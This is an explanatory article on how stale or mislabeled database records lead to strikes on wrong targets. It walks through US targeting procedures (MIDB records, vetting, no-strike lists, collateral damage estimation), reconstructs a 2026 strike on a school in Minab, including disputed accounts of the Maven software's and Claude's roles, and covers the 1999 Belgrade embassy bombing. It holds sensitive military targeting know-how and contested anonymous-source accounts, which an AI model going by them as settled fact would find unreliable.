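# How Wrong Data Leads to Strikes on the Wrong Targets in Automated Military Systems

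## How a database record becomes a strike

Targeting is how armed forces choose what to attack, match a weapon to it and judge the result. Most of the work happens away from the fighting, often years before it. Analysts keep files on foreign buildings, military units and people, and planners draw target lists from those files. A missile may follow a coordinate measured in peacetime. If the file is wrong, the missile can hit the wrong place even when everyone who handles the file afterwards does their job properly.

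An upstream data error is a mistake in a record, label, coordinate or sensor setting that exists before the decision to strike and that the decision relies on. Investigators and journalists have looked for such errors in disasters from the US Navy's shooting down of Iran Air 655 in 1988 to the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026. Armed forces now use software to search, sort and rank targets, and this software can spread a wrong entry further and faster than a clerk could.

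The most detailed public rules are in three documents from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff: *Target Development Standards* (2016), *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) and *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018). Later editions may differ in detail. The target standards run to 230 pages marked "For Official Use Only" and became public only through a disclosure that Aftergood (2016) reported. The United States also restricts distribution of some material, including ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), which covers targets that turn up at short notice. Other armed forces publish less. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting (AJP-3.9)*, which the British government has put online, covers targeting only at the level of senior commanders and their staffs. An earlier edition, NATO's *AJP-3.9* (2016), refers British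 users to a separate national policy for the UK's own operations.

### Five ways for a record to be wrong

Imagine a vehicle repair workshop inside an army depot on the edge of a small town. Its entry in a military database can mislead in five ways.

- A stale record was true when somebody made it and has since become false: the army leaves, a clinic moves in, and the entry still describes a workshop.
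- A wrong coordinate puts the right building in the wrong place: the entry describes the workshop correctly but locates it 200 metres away, on a block of flats.
- A label error attaches the wrong category: the building was always the town's bus garage, and an analyst took it for an army one.
- A wrong association joins two records that do not belong together: an analyst files a report about another depot of the same name under this one.
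- A missing record leaves a gap where an entry should be: nobody ever entered the kindergarten across the road.

A stale record and a label error can look identical on a screen. Fresh imagery may show that a record is stale, but someone has to check the original evidence to find a label error, because the label was wrong from the start.

Misreading a live video feed is a different error from relying on a false record. A drone operator can mistake a spade for a rifle even when every record in the case is correct. Better cameras and calmer crews would help prevent that mistake, but they would not correct a false database entry.

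### From entry to aim point

The workshop first enters the targeting process as a record in the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), the US military's main database of foreign facilities and forces. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) manages this ageing system and has been working to replace it. An analyst sees the building on satellite images and opens a record with a name, a coordinate for the building's centre, a description and a five-digit category code for its function. The code is 43420 for a medical clinic, for instance, and 49610 for a primary or secondary school. The depot has a "Basic Encyclopedia" number, and the workshop gets that number plus its own suffix. Everything added later about the workshop, including aim points, votes and places on lists, is linked to this identifier.

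The Joint Chiefs of Staff's target standards warn against confusing an installation (the depot) with a facility (the workshop). The later checks apply to the individual facility. An analyst who draws the outline too wide at this stage can include a neighbour's building as part of the army's.

For facilities, only a "responsible producer", the office assigned to that subject, can create, change or delete records in the controlled part of the database. A targeteer (the specialist who builds target files) who notices a discrepancy has to send that office a change request. Analysts also grade their confidence in each written remark, and if they don't, the system enters "Truth Cannot Be Judged". The standards define a remark's date as the day somebody wrote or revised it, so an analyst could give an old judgement a new date without looking at the building again.

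Target development comes next. Suppose the regional command wants a plan for crippling this army's transport. Its targeteers nominate the workshop and build an electronic folder that describes the building's appearance, what it does for the enemy and why that matters, the effects of its loss, and its critical parts, with sources for all of it. They read the existing record first, then imagery, intercepted communications and agents' reports, and ask the intelligence agencies for updates where the record looks old or incomplete. This research could in principle catch any of the five errors, but it starts from what the database already holds. A separate reviewer then checks that the folder meets the standard before the workshop becomes a "candidate target".

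The coordinate in the record is accurate enough to find the building but not to guide a bomb, so a certified analyst measures an aim point in latitude, longitude and elevation, usually after the target has passed validation. The aim point's record includes the likely error in feet, the source images and the name of a quality controller. Nobody may edit a faulty aim point; its owner must delete it and create a new one under a new identifier. These precautions work well against a wrong coordinate but do little about a stale record, because measuring a building's position accurately doesn't reveal who is inside. The standards even allow analysts to measure from old imagery, as long as the reference data remain valid.

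### Vetting, validation and the wait

Target vetting checks whether the intelligence behind the workshop's folder is accurate. The CIA, the DIA, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (maps and imagery) and the National Security Agency (intercepted communications) normally take part. They get about twenty candidate targets at a time and have ten working days to reply, or 48 hours at most if the command can justify the rush. Each agency examines nine elements of the folder, including location, function and sources, then votes to concur, concur with comments, disagree or abstain.

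Vetting is the stage best placed to catch a label error or a wrong association, but it catches a stale record only if one of the agencies has looked at the building recently. Each agency votes using its own kind of intelligence, and its task is to confirm that the building performs the function already listed in the database. If the imagery agency has a new picture of ambulances at the door, the workshop fails vetting. Without a new picture, several agencies can vote in favour based on the same old one.

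Commanders may also skip vetting, though the Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against skipping it and recommend vetting above all for riskier targets, such as those in towns. Military units, personnel and equipment that "clearly perform a military function" do not need vetting. Somebody who wrongly classifies a group of people as a military unit therefore removes the check that might have exposed the mistake.

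Target validation is a different check, on whether striking the target would be lawful and serve the commander's aims. Operations staff usually run it, a military lawyer advises, and the commander or a delegated senior officer decides. They read the folder, the votes, the rules of engagement and the commander's guidance, and can reject a target that is useless or protected. But an army vehicle workshop is a lawful target in most wars, so if the folder wrongly identifies the building as one, the lawyer can apply the law correctly and still advise that the strike is lawful.

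Validation puts the workshop on a list of targets valid for planning. The workshop needs a second validation, for engagement, when operations approach, which may be years later. The Joint Chiefs of Staff explain in their general targeting doctrine that regional commands keep databases of targets for contingency plans, which cover wars that may never happen. The target standards call for a review of each plan's target lists at least every three years and recommend a recheck of aim points every five. As written, the aim-point recheck is serious, since it includes current imagery and the building's function.

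Each command also sets a limit on how old the intelligence may be, after which a target should drop off the list and go through vetting and validation again. Before then, a target returns to vetting only if somebody has observed a significant change in its function, so a change that nobody looks for doesn't trigger a review. In *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets* (2026), a former intelligence officer from the 1999 Kosovo air war says that after hundreds of targets it takes discipline to see an old one with fresh eyes, and that the assessment in the database has "a certain inertia" because it is easier to leave it alone than to question it.

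### The no-strike list and the estimate of civilian harm

The workshop must also pass a check against the no-strike list, which covers protected places such as hospitals, schools and embassies. The regional command owns this list, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff describe how to start one by searching the MIDB for a core set of category codes, including all those that begin with 434 (medical facilities) and 496 (civilian schools). Staff then compare the no-strike list with the target lists to find places that appear on both.

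The no-strike list draws largely on the same database as the target lists. If the clinic still has a workshop's code, the search misses it and the comparison shows no conflict. The instruction also lets diplomats, allies and other government departments report protected places, and a command may add an unverified place at once if it seems at risk. The DIA looks for common errors, such as two identification numbers for one site, a name that does not match its number, or a wrong category code. A protected place inside a military base must have a separate record. Staff must assume that it really is protected unless they can confirm otherwise, but this rule would save the clinic only if somebody had noticed it.

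When there is no target list or designated search area to guide them, the agencies are to record protected sites in the national capital first, then in regional capitals, then in cities by size, and last in towns of under 20,000 people. A protected building that an enemy takes over gets a second, military record. If nothing suggests a return to civilian use within twelve months, staff should remove the protected record and keep the site under review. If the enemy leaves in the thirteenth month, the building has only a military record until someone corrects it.

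Next, a trained analyst estimates the harm to civilians around the target. The method has five levels of increasingly detailed analysis of the weapon and its surroundings, and the last produces a casualty estimate from population density tables. If the estimate exceeds the limit for the operation, the decision goes to a higher authority. The imagery should be no more than 90 days old, or 180 if the commander grants a waiver and nothing suggests a change nearby. It is the most recent view of the area in the process and the best chance of finding a site missing from the database, such as the kindergarten.

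The analyst who estimates collateral damage looks mainly at what surrounds the target. When the Joint Chiefs of Staff revised the method in 2015, they reworded its first question to clarify that identifying the target is not primarily this analyst's job. If the database lists a building as purely military, the estimate would normally not count any patients inside it. The 90-day rule applies only to the imagery used for the estimate and, according to a footnote, sets no standard for updating the database.

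### Approval, strike and damage assessment

In wartime, the air, land and sea commands nominate targets from the approved lists. A coordination board merges and ranks the nominations, and the joint force commander, or a delegate, approves the result. Some sensitive targets go to the defense secretary or the president. These people read summaries that include a ranked list, the expected effect, the restrictions and the casualty estimate. They can catch a bad priority or a political risk, but are unlikely to notice a wrong category code unless one of them knows the town.

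The unit that will carry out the attack then plans its route and timing, and staff must check the target once more against the latest no-strike list. Everyone involved shares a duty to identify the target correctly, but some can see more than others. A pilot with a good camera might notice ambulances, but a ship's crew firing a cruise missile at a stored coordinate from hundreds of kilometres away will not see them.

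Some strikes follow a shorter process called "dynamic" targeting, which deals with targets that appear or become important during current operations, usually within the same 24 hours. The same standards of care apply in principle, but staff may know much less about the target when they attack it. Stored data still matter because the no-strike list and the records of neighbouring buildings were compiled before the need to strike arose.

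In damage assessment, the last step, intelligence staff compare images from before and after the strike, estimate how much of the target's function was lost, and advise whether to strike again. They might discover that the building listed as a workshop was a clinic, too late to protect the people inside. They might also miss the error, because a flattened roof is the expected result whichever it was. The false entry then stays in the files, and the strike is recorded as a success.

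### Where software comes in

Most military AI in this process is decision-support software, which gathers data and proposes or ranks options while a person makes the formal decision. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among several techniques. Image classifiers pick out vehicles, aircraft or buildings in pictures. Sensor fusion combines satellites, radar, intercepted signals and other feeds into one view. Other programs rank possible actions, and language models draft briefings or answer questions in plain English. In the workshop's story, classifiers and fusion are used mostly at the start, when analysts find and describe things, and ranking is used when staff select and prioritise targets. A language model could be used wherever somebody reads a summary instead of the folder.

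The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that US forces use to combine intelligence and plan strikes. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to sort through drone footage. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the system now combines radar signals, satellite and drone imagery and electronic communications into a common picture, lists targets by type, ranks them by importance, and proposes a unit and a weapon for each. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that it replaced "eight or nine systems". Klare dates the addition of Anthropic's language model, Claude, to late 2024. By May 2026, the US military had barred Anthropic and turned to other companies, including OpenAI. Klare does not say whether the "other sources" that Maven draws on include MIDB records.

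By the White House's count, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran in the first 38 days of the 2026 war, or about 340 a day. Vetting that many in batches of twenty would take about 650 batches. These figures suggest that such a campaign must rely heavily on work done earlier. They don't prove that anyone skipped a check, because many of the targets had probably passed vetting in peacetime and others would not have needed it.

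Wrong data can reach an AI system through its training data or through the data it retrieves. Training data are the examples a model learns from before anyone uses it. If many of the "military garages" in a classifier's training pictures were really bus depots, the classifier will tend to make the same mistake in towns that weren't in the pictures. The fix is to correct the labels and retrain it. Retrieved data are documents or records that a system looks up during use and passes to the model. If a language model retrieves the workshop's entry and reports "army vehicle repair", it has summarised the entry accurately. The error is in the entry itself, so retraining the model would not fix it.

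Weapons that select their own targets are a separate class, and Wood and colleagues argue that criticism of one class of system often does not apply to another. A fully autonomous weapon applies its own classifier to whatever its sensors detect, so a label error in the training data can lead directly to an attack on an object for which no analyst created a record. A cruise missile flying to a stored coordinate is not such a weapon, even if its crew can see little, because people chose the building it is meant to hit.

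## The Minab school strike of 2026

On Saturday 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town near the Strait of Hormuz. The school stood next to a Revolutionary Guard naval base that US forces were attacking that day, and its building had once been part of the base. By most accounts, American records still listed the building as military about ten years after a wall went up between it and the base.

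The Pentagon gave the inquiry to a general from outside Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East. By mid-October it had not published the findings, and *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (Common Dreams, 2026) reported that it meant to wait until after the November midterm elections. No release has been reported since. Cohen's July report for CNN, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, quotes three unnamed sources who said that nobody had ordered the usual intelligence study, the third and most thorough stage of damage assessment, which the DIA normally carries out. A US official replied that the independent inquiry took its place.

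Anyone can check the satellite images, the videos and the names of the dead, but almost everything known about what happened inside the American targeting system comes from anonymous officials.

### What hit the school

The United States almost certainly fired the missiles. Citing unnamed officials, the New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that the military's preliminary inquiry had reached this conclusion. A video that the newspaper verified shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the base beside the school, and no other country in the war uses Tomahawks. A map of US strikes that the military showed journalists on 4 March did not name Minab, but Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* points out a red diamond at the town's location. President Trump at first blamed Iran, and in July said only that an American mistake was "possible".

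Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded that the attackers used accurate guided munitions, and ruled out weapons whose guidance had failed. A New York Times analysis of satellite images, carried by TribLive, found precision hits on the school and at least six Guard buildings. Wes Bryant, who advised the Pentagon on targeting and civilian harm until 2025 and has since criticised the administration, called all of the hits "picture perfect". The weapons worked, so the mistake lay in the choice of target. NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026) suggested on 4 March that outdated targeting information was the cause, and a week later Ali and Stewart (2026), writing for Reuters, cited sources who gave the same explanation.

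Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. The monitoring group Airwars (2026) has the firmest count because it has identified at least 157 people by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or under. A later passage in the same record still gives an older minimum of 152. Iranian state media reported 168 dead and Iranian officials at least 175. In April the prosecutor of Minab County lowered the figure of 168 to 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and an unborn child. Cohen cites Iranian state media for a toll of 168 children and 14 adults, which matches no other count.

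The time of the strike is also uncertain. The bombing of Iran began at about 9.45 a.m., and the provincial governor said that the school was hit at 10.45, according to Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). But a teacher who survived told Iranian media that the first missile struck at around 11.16. A father who lost two sons told The Washington Post that he arrived at about 11.20 and was waiting at the door when the attack began (*Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, 2026). Saturday is a school day in Iran, and many children were still inside, although staff had been phoning parents to collect them.

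### From naval base to school

Officials briefed on the inquiry told The New York Times that the site was originally part of the base and that the building had not always been a school, though it is unclear when the school opened. If they are right, the site's record was out of date rather than mislabeled from the start.

Satellite images show roughly when the school was separated from the base. According to a CNN comparison summarised for the Chinese news agency Xinhua by Yuan (2026), in *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*, the two shared one enclosure in 2013, but by 2016 a fence divided them and the school had its own entrance. The Washington Post dates the wall to 2015 and the new entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016. The New York Times found that watchtowers near the building were gone, the school had three public entrances, a sports field had been painted on the asphalt, and the walls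 had been painted blue and pink. A play area is visible on Google Earth from 2017. An image from 2018 shows a football pitch, playground markings and rows for assembly, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised by Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a strongly partisan newsletter. In an image from December 2025, less than three months before the strike, people are playing in the yard.

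Anyone could have identified the school online, without satellite imagery. Reuters found that it had a colourful website, had been online for years and was included in a list of Iranian businesses.

Accounts of what the American record contained differ. One unnamed source told the Post that the building was listed as a factory and was an approved target. Another knew of an arms depot in the same area but could not say whether the missile had missed the depot or officials had mistaken the school for it. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, says the building was classified as a naval facility. An Iranian news agency quoted by Airwars describes a large complex around the school with a clinic, a car repair shop and a centre for making furniture and household appliances. The factory label may have belonged to one of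 these neighbours, in which case the error would be linking the label to the wrong building rather than failing to update an old record. This is a guess, since nobody has published the entry, and most of the official sources describe old data.

One of two safeguards that should have caught the change at this stage was the responsible office's duty to keep the record current. A person familiar with the process told the Post that this office was probably either Central Command's intelligence staff or the DIA. According to The New York Times, the DIA had long given Iran's navy a lower priority than Iran's missiles, China and North Korea. A US defense official told the Post that analysts work from large sets of potential targets going back years, and that changes on the ground may go unnoticed. These accounts suggest neglect of a minor site, but they don't identify anyone who looked at the building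 and misidentified it.

The other safeguard was the no-strike list, which should have included the school. In a reconstruction by the news agency AP, an anonymous US official said that the people who developed targets did not know the building was a school. Bryant told AP that when he worked at the Pentagon, staff there knew the list was out of date. A military code in the shared database would have kept both safeguards from protecting the school.

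### The analyst who noticed

An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and flagged them in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official target database, according to the Los Angeles Times report, as relayed by The Decoder. Erfan attributes much the same account to Bloomberg, and AP's official said that an analyst had identified the school "as early as seven years ago" but that word of it had not spread far enough between staffs and agencies. A letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, released by Senator Kaine's office (2026), repeats the story but cites public reporting, so it adds no independent support. The three news organisations may have spoken to some of the same people.

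The accounts differ on what the analyst found. AP's official said the analyst had identified the building as a school. In The Decoder's summary, the analyst "noticed changes", and Kaine's letter mentions concerns about the accuracy of the military assessment. An entry identifying the building as a school would have been grounds to take it off any target list, while a note that the layout had changed might only have prompted an order for a new image.

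Either way, an analyst looked at the site and spotted the problem seven years before the attack. The correction then had to reach the office that controlled the record. Under the target standards, this is normally done through a formal change request, but none of these accounts mentions one. The mistake is easy to understand if the analyst assumed that entries in one system would show up in the other. Later users of the database had no way of knowing that a colleague had already questioned the label.

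### Reviews that left the label in place

People reviewed the building several times after 2019, according to the Los Angeles Times, but nobody updated the database. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reports that the target was based on seven-year-old imagery.

Old imagery alone can't explain the failure. Seven-year-old imagery would date from about 2019, and the pitch and playground were already visible in 2018. Either the reviewers missed the school in an image that showed it, or the image was older or poorer than reported, or they were checking something else, such as whether the building was still standing and its coordinate was right, which they could do without looking at the yard.

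Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes the last of these reviews, citing former military officials and other unnamed sources. In the final 24 to 48 hours, human reviewers would have checked that the targets were legitimate. If something had seemed odd, they could have asked for computer-vision software to compare old and new images pixel by pixel. Nobody has said whether they did. Albergotti's sources call the changes at the school subtle, and argue that reviewers who did not compare current photographs with earlier ones had little reason to doubt the military label. A new wall may well be subtle from above, but a painted sports field is easier to notice, especially for a reviewer whose job is to check what a building is used for.

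Bryant was less forgiving, and in an on-record interview with The Intercept (2026) he called the strike a "failure in fundamental targeting doctrine and standards". He said that relying on outdated imagery was common, but that the first image and intelligence a targeteer receives are only a starting point.

It is still unclear whether anyone vetted the target properly before the war. The Decoder reports that Central Command reviewed its targets, but the Los Angeles Times could not establish whether the review included formal vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the newspaper it would be unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign. Three people familiar with the process told the Post that older targets may not have been vetted again.

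How many checks failed depends partly on how long the school had been a target. The United States had planned for a war with Iran for decades, and one former senior defense official told the Post that they would be surprised if the facility was not already on a list. Another source said that planners added hundreds of locations in the last weeks before the attack and that the school may or may not have been among them. If it was an old target, several rounds of checks failed in peacetime, when there was no particular hurry. If it was a late addition, it may have gone through only one rushed check. Reports of repeated reviews suggest that it was an old target, although those reviews may have covered the school's database record rather than a nomination to attack it.

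Israel also supplied intelligence for many targets, according to two of the Post's sources. An Israeli military spokesman said repeated checks had found no connection between Israel's forces and the school. That statement did not rule out that Israeli information had contributed to the American file, and the Post could not determine whether it had.

### The label reaches Central Command

People briefed on the preliminary findings told The New York Times that the DIA had passed the building's "target coding" to Central Command with a military label. Officers at Central Command then used the agency's old data to create the strike coordinates. This is probably the best-supported step inside the targeting system, because a US official and another source also told the Post that the early findings pointed to an American strike and an intelligence error. The evidence still comes from anonymous briefings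 about an unfinished inquiry.

The account also makes a simple coordinate error less likely. Somebody had to choose the school building as an aim point, and at least one missile then hit it accurately. The Post's source who mentioned the arms depot left open a mix-up between neighbouring buildings, and nothing public rules it out. But The New York Times reports that the school building's label was already wrong when the label reached Central Command.

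Central Command was supposed to check the data it received. According to The New York Times, intelligence officers are expected to update old DIA information with images or data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. They sometimes skip this step in the opening days of a war. A legal review would have started from the same label. In March, investigators did not yet fully understand how the old data had reached Central Command or whether the DIA had newer information. They were also examining the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's work.

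According to a summary of CNN's 7 July report in Just Security's *Early Edition* (2026), three sources said that critical databases contained warnings that intelligence on potential Iranian targets was severely out of date, but senior commanders bypassed them and approved some of the strikes anyway. Two of the sources gave "expediency" as the reason. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes the warnings as repeated, and an earlier Common Dreams article describes them as messages that senior officials received. Yuan names the MIDB and its intended successor, MARS, as systems in which the warnings appeared.

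Yuan also relays the sources' explanation. In the last stage before the war and for weeks afterwards, Pentagon leaders pressed junior officers to produce targets quickly. Short of time, analysts first updated the "high-level" targets, chiefly missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile equipment that could threaten US forces directly. Many "low-level" targets, including the school, were not updated, and some of the information on them was ten years old.

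Updating the mobile targets first made some sense. A launcher can move within an hour, so yesterday's location may be useless, and a missed launcher can kill American troops. Building records seem safe to leave for later because buildings don't move, but their occupants can change, as they had in Minab.

If CNN's sources are right, the commanders knew that some of their information was unreliable when they approved the targets. This is a more serious failure than missing a note in an unconnected tool. But the warnings seem to have been general ones that the information on Iranian targets needed an update, and there is no report of one that singled out the school. When hundreds of records carry the same warning, it is little help in finding the one that matters, and the only safe response is to check them all or leave the unchecked targets alone. The commanders approved targets without checking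 all the records. CNN's sources don't name the commanders, and the government's only public response to the allegation has been to repeat that its investigation continues.

### A thousand targets, and one person for civilian harm

According to Erfan's summary of Bloomberg, US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or more than one every 90 seconds. By 11 March the total was 5,500. Much of the preparation came earlier, but Bloomberg's sources said staff had drastically less time to finalise targets than in past conflicts. One of the Post's sources thought the volume of data and targets could have overwhelmed the DIA analysts working inside Central Command.

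The Pentagon had also cut the staff whose job was to protect civilians. Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's orders reduced the department's civilian-harm workforce by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people. It also reported that the team at Central Command went from ten people to one, and that no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the attack. Bryant, who had worked at the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, supported part of this account on the record, telling AP that Hegseth slashed the office and that this stopped its work on updating the no-strike lists. A former Pentagon official, speaking anonymously, called the bombing a natural result of the cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality.

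Blaming the strike on the Center's staff cuts probably claims too much. The cuts did not create the wrong record or hide the correction. The building became a school around 2016, the analyst's note was lost in 2019, and the Center did not exist until Congress ordered its creation in late 2022. Bryant himself says that the no-strike list was already out of date when he worked there. The cuts did remove people who might have caught the error in the last weeks, and the one person left to cover a campaign of this size had little chance of catching it. It is hard to say whether ten people would have found this school among so many targets.

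The shortage of targeting specialists began even earlier. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. He still saw no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. A US official similarly told Cohen that the failures "went back years" and involved several layers of possible mistakes.

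### The dispute over AI

Many people immediately suspected AI. Central Command was using the Maven Smart System with Claude built in, and the Pentagon was in a public dispute with Anthropic at the time. The first detailed reports suggested otherwise. In March, officials told The New York Times that investigators had looked at AI models and other software, and that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which the officials thought was a common human one.

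A week later, Albergotti's sources also blamed the thousands of people who collect intelligence, study satellite photographs and build target lists for possible wars. Albergotti himself argued that AI would be unlikely to make this error, because software can take in far more material than human analysts and a simple internet search would have found the school. That may be true of a system set up to search the internet and question old labels. But we can infer little from it about Maven as Central Command was using it in February, and if such a check was possible, somebody had still left it out.

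Bloomberg's September report, which cited officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished review, had a different emphasis. According to Erfan's summary, investigators found that overreliance on AI had contributed to the strike, along with flawed intelligence, old imagery and staff cuts. Maven had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not. Vedomosti's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Russian newspaper summary, lists similar causes: outdated intelligence, late updates to satellite images and excessive trust in AI.

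Some headlines went well beyond this. Erfan's says the Pentagon blamed AI, and that of a French article, *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, says investigators named Palantir's software as the origin of the strike, but the text of both articles describes AI as a contributing factor.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The company has an obvious interest in denying responsibility, but its statement about the data is consistent with everything else known about the case. The military label came from an intelligence record, and no one has reported that Maven or Claude invented it. Palantir's answer does not address the complaint that staff relied too heavily on the software, which can happen even when the software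 works as intended.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. If Bloomberg's sources are right, people at Central Command showed an unusual form of this bias by taking the absence of an alarm as a sign that the data were sound. Users can make that mistake only if nobody has explained what the software does and doesn't check. Palantir's statement suggests that the company never saw finding bad intelligence as part of Maven's function, though some Central Command staff apparently did.

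Bloomberg's account is hard to reconcile with CNN's. If MIDB and MARS both displayed warnings that the intelligence was old, it is unclear why anyone would wait for Maven to point it out. Commanders may have seen the warnings while the staff who relied on Maven did not. Or the staff may have known that the data were old in general and hoped the software would find the particular records that were wrong. Nobody has reported whether the database warnings appeared in Maven, so the public evidence is not enough to tell which explanation, if either, is right.

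It is also uncertain whether slower work would have saved the school. Reviewers had years before the war to notice it and did not, which is the best reason to doubt that Maven made the difference. But software made it practical to prepare targets faster than people could check them, and CNN's sources blame the missing update on the pressure for more targets. Most plausibly, people created the error and left it in place, and Maven helped to shorten the last period in which they could have found it. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026), an essay in Opinio Juris, takes a similar view, arguing that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence but can amplify existing failures. Another essay, on the legal site Lawfare, identifies poor information fed into a target-selection system as the likely cause. Both rely on press reports rather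 than new evidence.

Maven's exact role in choosing targets is also disputed. The Washington Post reported that Maven identified the targets for the operation, suggested them to planners, issued precise coordinates and ranked them by importance. The New York Times reported that officers at Central Command created the coordinates for the school from DIA data. They may have done so inside Maven, so the two reports do not necessarily conflict. Albergotti's sources say that AI mostly helps find unknown or moving targets, whereas a fixed site such as the Minab base would normally have been on a list already. A former senior defense official warned the Post against assuming that Maven or generative AI had anything to do with the school.

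For Claude, the accounts are these:

- The New York Times reports that Claude does not directly create targets, but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers.
- Albergotti describes a narrower task, in which language models scan and summarise relevant documents and pass the results to Maven.
- The Washington Post credits the combination of Maven and Claude with speeding up the campaign, without separating what each of them did.
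- The Decoder, drawing on earlier reports, has Claude inside Maven and about 1,000 suggested targets on the first day.
- A source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon* that the military was using Claude extensively in Iran but that it did not draw up lists of targets.

Some of this disagreement may be about words. If a model summarises a file and the summary moves a building up a list, some people might call that identifying a point of interest and others might call it suggesting a target. The Channel 4 source has a reason to distance Claude from the school strike, and Anthropic and Palantir both declined to comment to the Post. None of the accounts includes a log of Claude's prompts and outputs about Minab. If Claude did summarise the site's record, the summary would probably have included the military label, unless Claude also had access to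 the 2019 note or the school's website.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" and that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. A person probably did approve the Minab strike, relying on a label that other people had failed to correct for about a decade. Palantir has since added a function to Maven that re-examines the underlying intelligence and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers missed.

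## Official inquiries into wrong locations and coordinates

American officials have said far more about some earlier strikes than about Minab. The public can now follow the error almost step by step for two of them, the 1999 strike on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and the 2015 strike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The public explanation of a third, at Sayyd Alma Kalay in Afghanistan in 2001, depends on one unnamed official, and the full report on a fourth, in Kabul in 2021, remains classified.

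### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999

Around midnight on 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia over Kosovo, an American B-2 bomber dropped five 2,000-pound satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in New Belgrade, killing three people and injuring 20. The crew had orders to destroy the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, a Yugoslav agency that bought equipment for the military.

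*Oral Presentation by Under Secretary of State Thomas Pickering* (1999) gives the most detailed account of how the Chinese embassy in Belgrade was targeted. Pickering delivered this explanation to the Chinese government as a US envoy in June 1999. The CIA's *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999), which CIA director George Tenet presented to Congress that July, covers much of the same material.

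The CIA proposed the target. Its officers had the right street address, 2 Bulevar Umetnosti, but a satellite-guided bomb needs coordinates. In mid-April they consulted two local commercial maps, from 1989 and 1996, and an American government map from 1997. None marked the directorate or the embassy's current site, though the 1997 map showed an unidentified building where the embassy stood.

An intelligence officer in Washington then tried to work out where number 2 was. On the 1997 map, the officer marked three landmarks with known addresses, all about a mile east of Bulevar Umetnosti: the Hyatt hotel, the Intercontinental hotel and the headquarters of the Serbian Socialist Party. The officer drew parallel lines through these addresses and across the boulevard, then gave each crossing point the street number of the landmark on its line. This method works only if parallel streets share the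 same numbering, keep odd and even numbers on the same sides, and continue the sequence when a street changes its name. Several of these assumptions were false in New Belgrade, and the method led to a building on a side street about 300 metres from the headquarters the officer was trying to find.

The US military teaches this technique to soldiers who need a rough position for something they can't reach. Pickering called it "totally inappropriate for precision targeting". But the steps after the officer picked a building were precise. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *May 10 Background Briefing on China Embassy Bombing* (1999), an intelligence official said that an imagery analyst would have found the building's outline on the map accurate. The bombs hit the building the officer had picked. The error was in matching the address to that building, and careful measurement afterwards could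 not correct it.

At the same briefing, a journalist asked whether the targeting had relied on a single source, and the officials said no. Several sources had confirmed the address, but the location came from one person's estimate on a map.

### Why the checks agreed with the mistake

The target package went through three meetings at the CIA, and nobody explained or questioned how the officer had located the building. Tenet said the CIA did not normally assemble such packages alone and had no guidelines for doing so. The package carried no warning that the location was an estimate, so reviewers at European Command, the US headquarters running the campaign, and on the Joint Staff in Washington assumed it was correct. They discussed the directorate's military value, the choice of weapon and the risk to the neighbours.

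At the same hearing, John Hamre, the deputy defense secretary, testified that senior officers did not normally question a target's location at the approval stage, but would have done so in this case if the folder had explained how the location was determined (Hamre, 1999, *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia*). He suggested including that explanation in future folders. Today's aim-point records provide only part of it, in the form of source images and margins of error.

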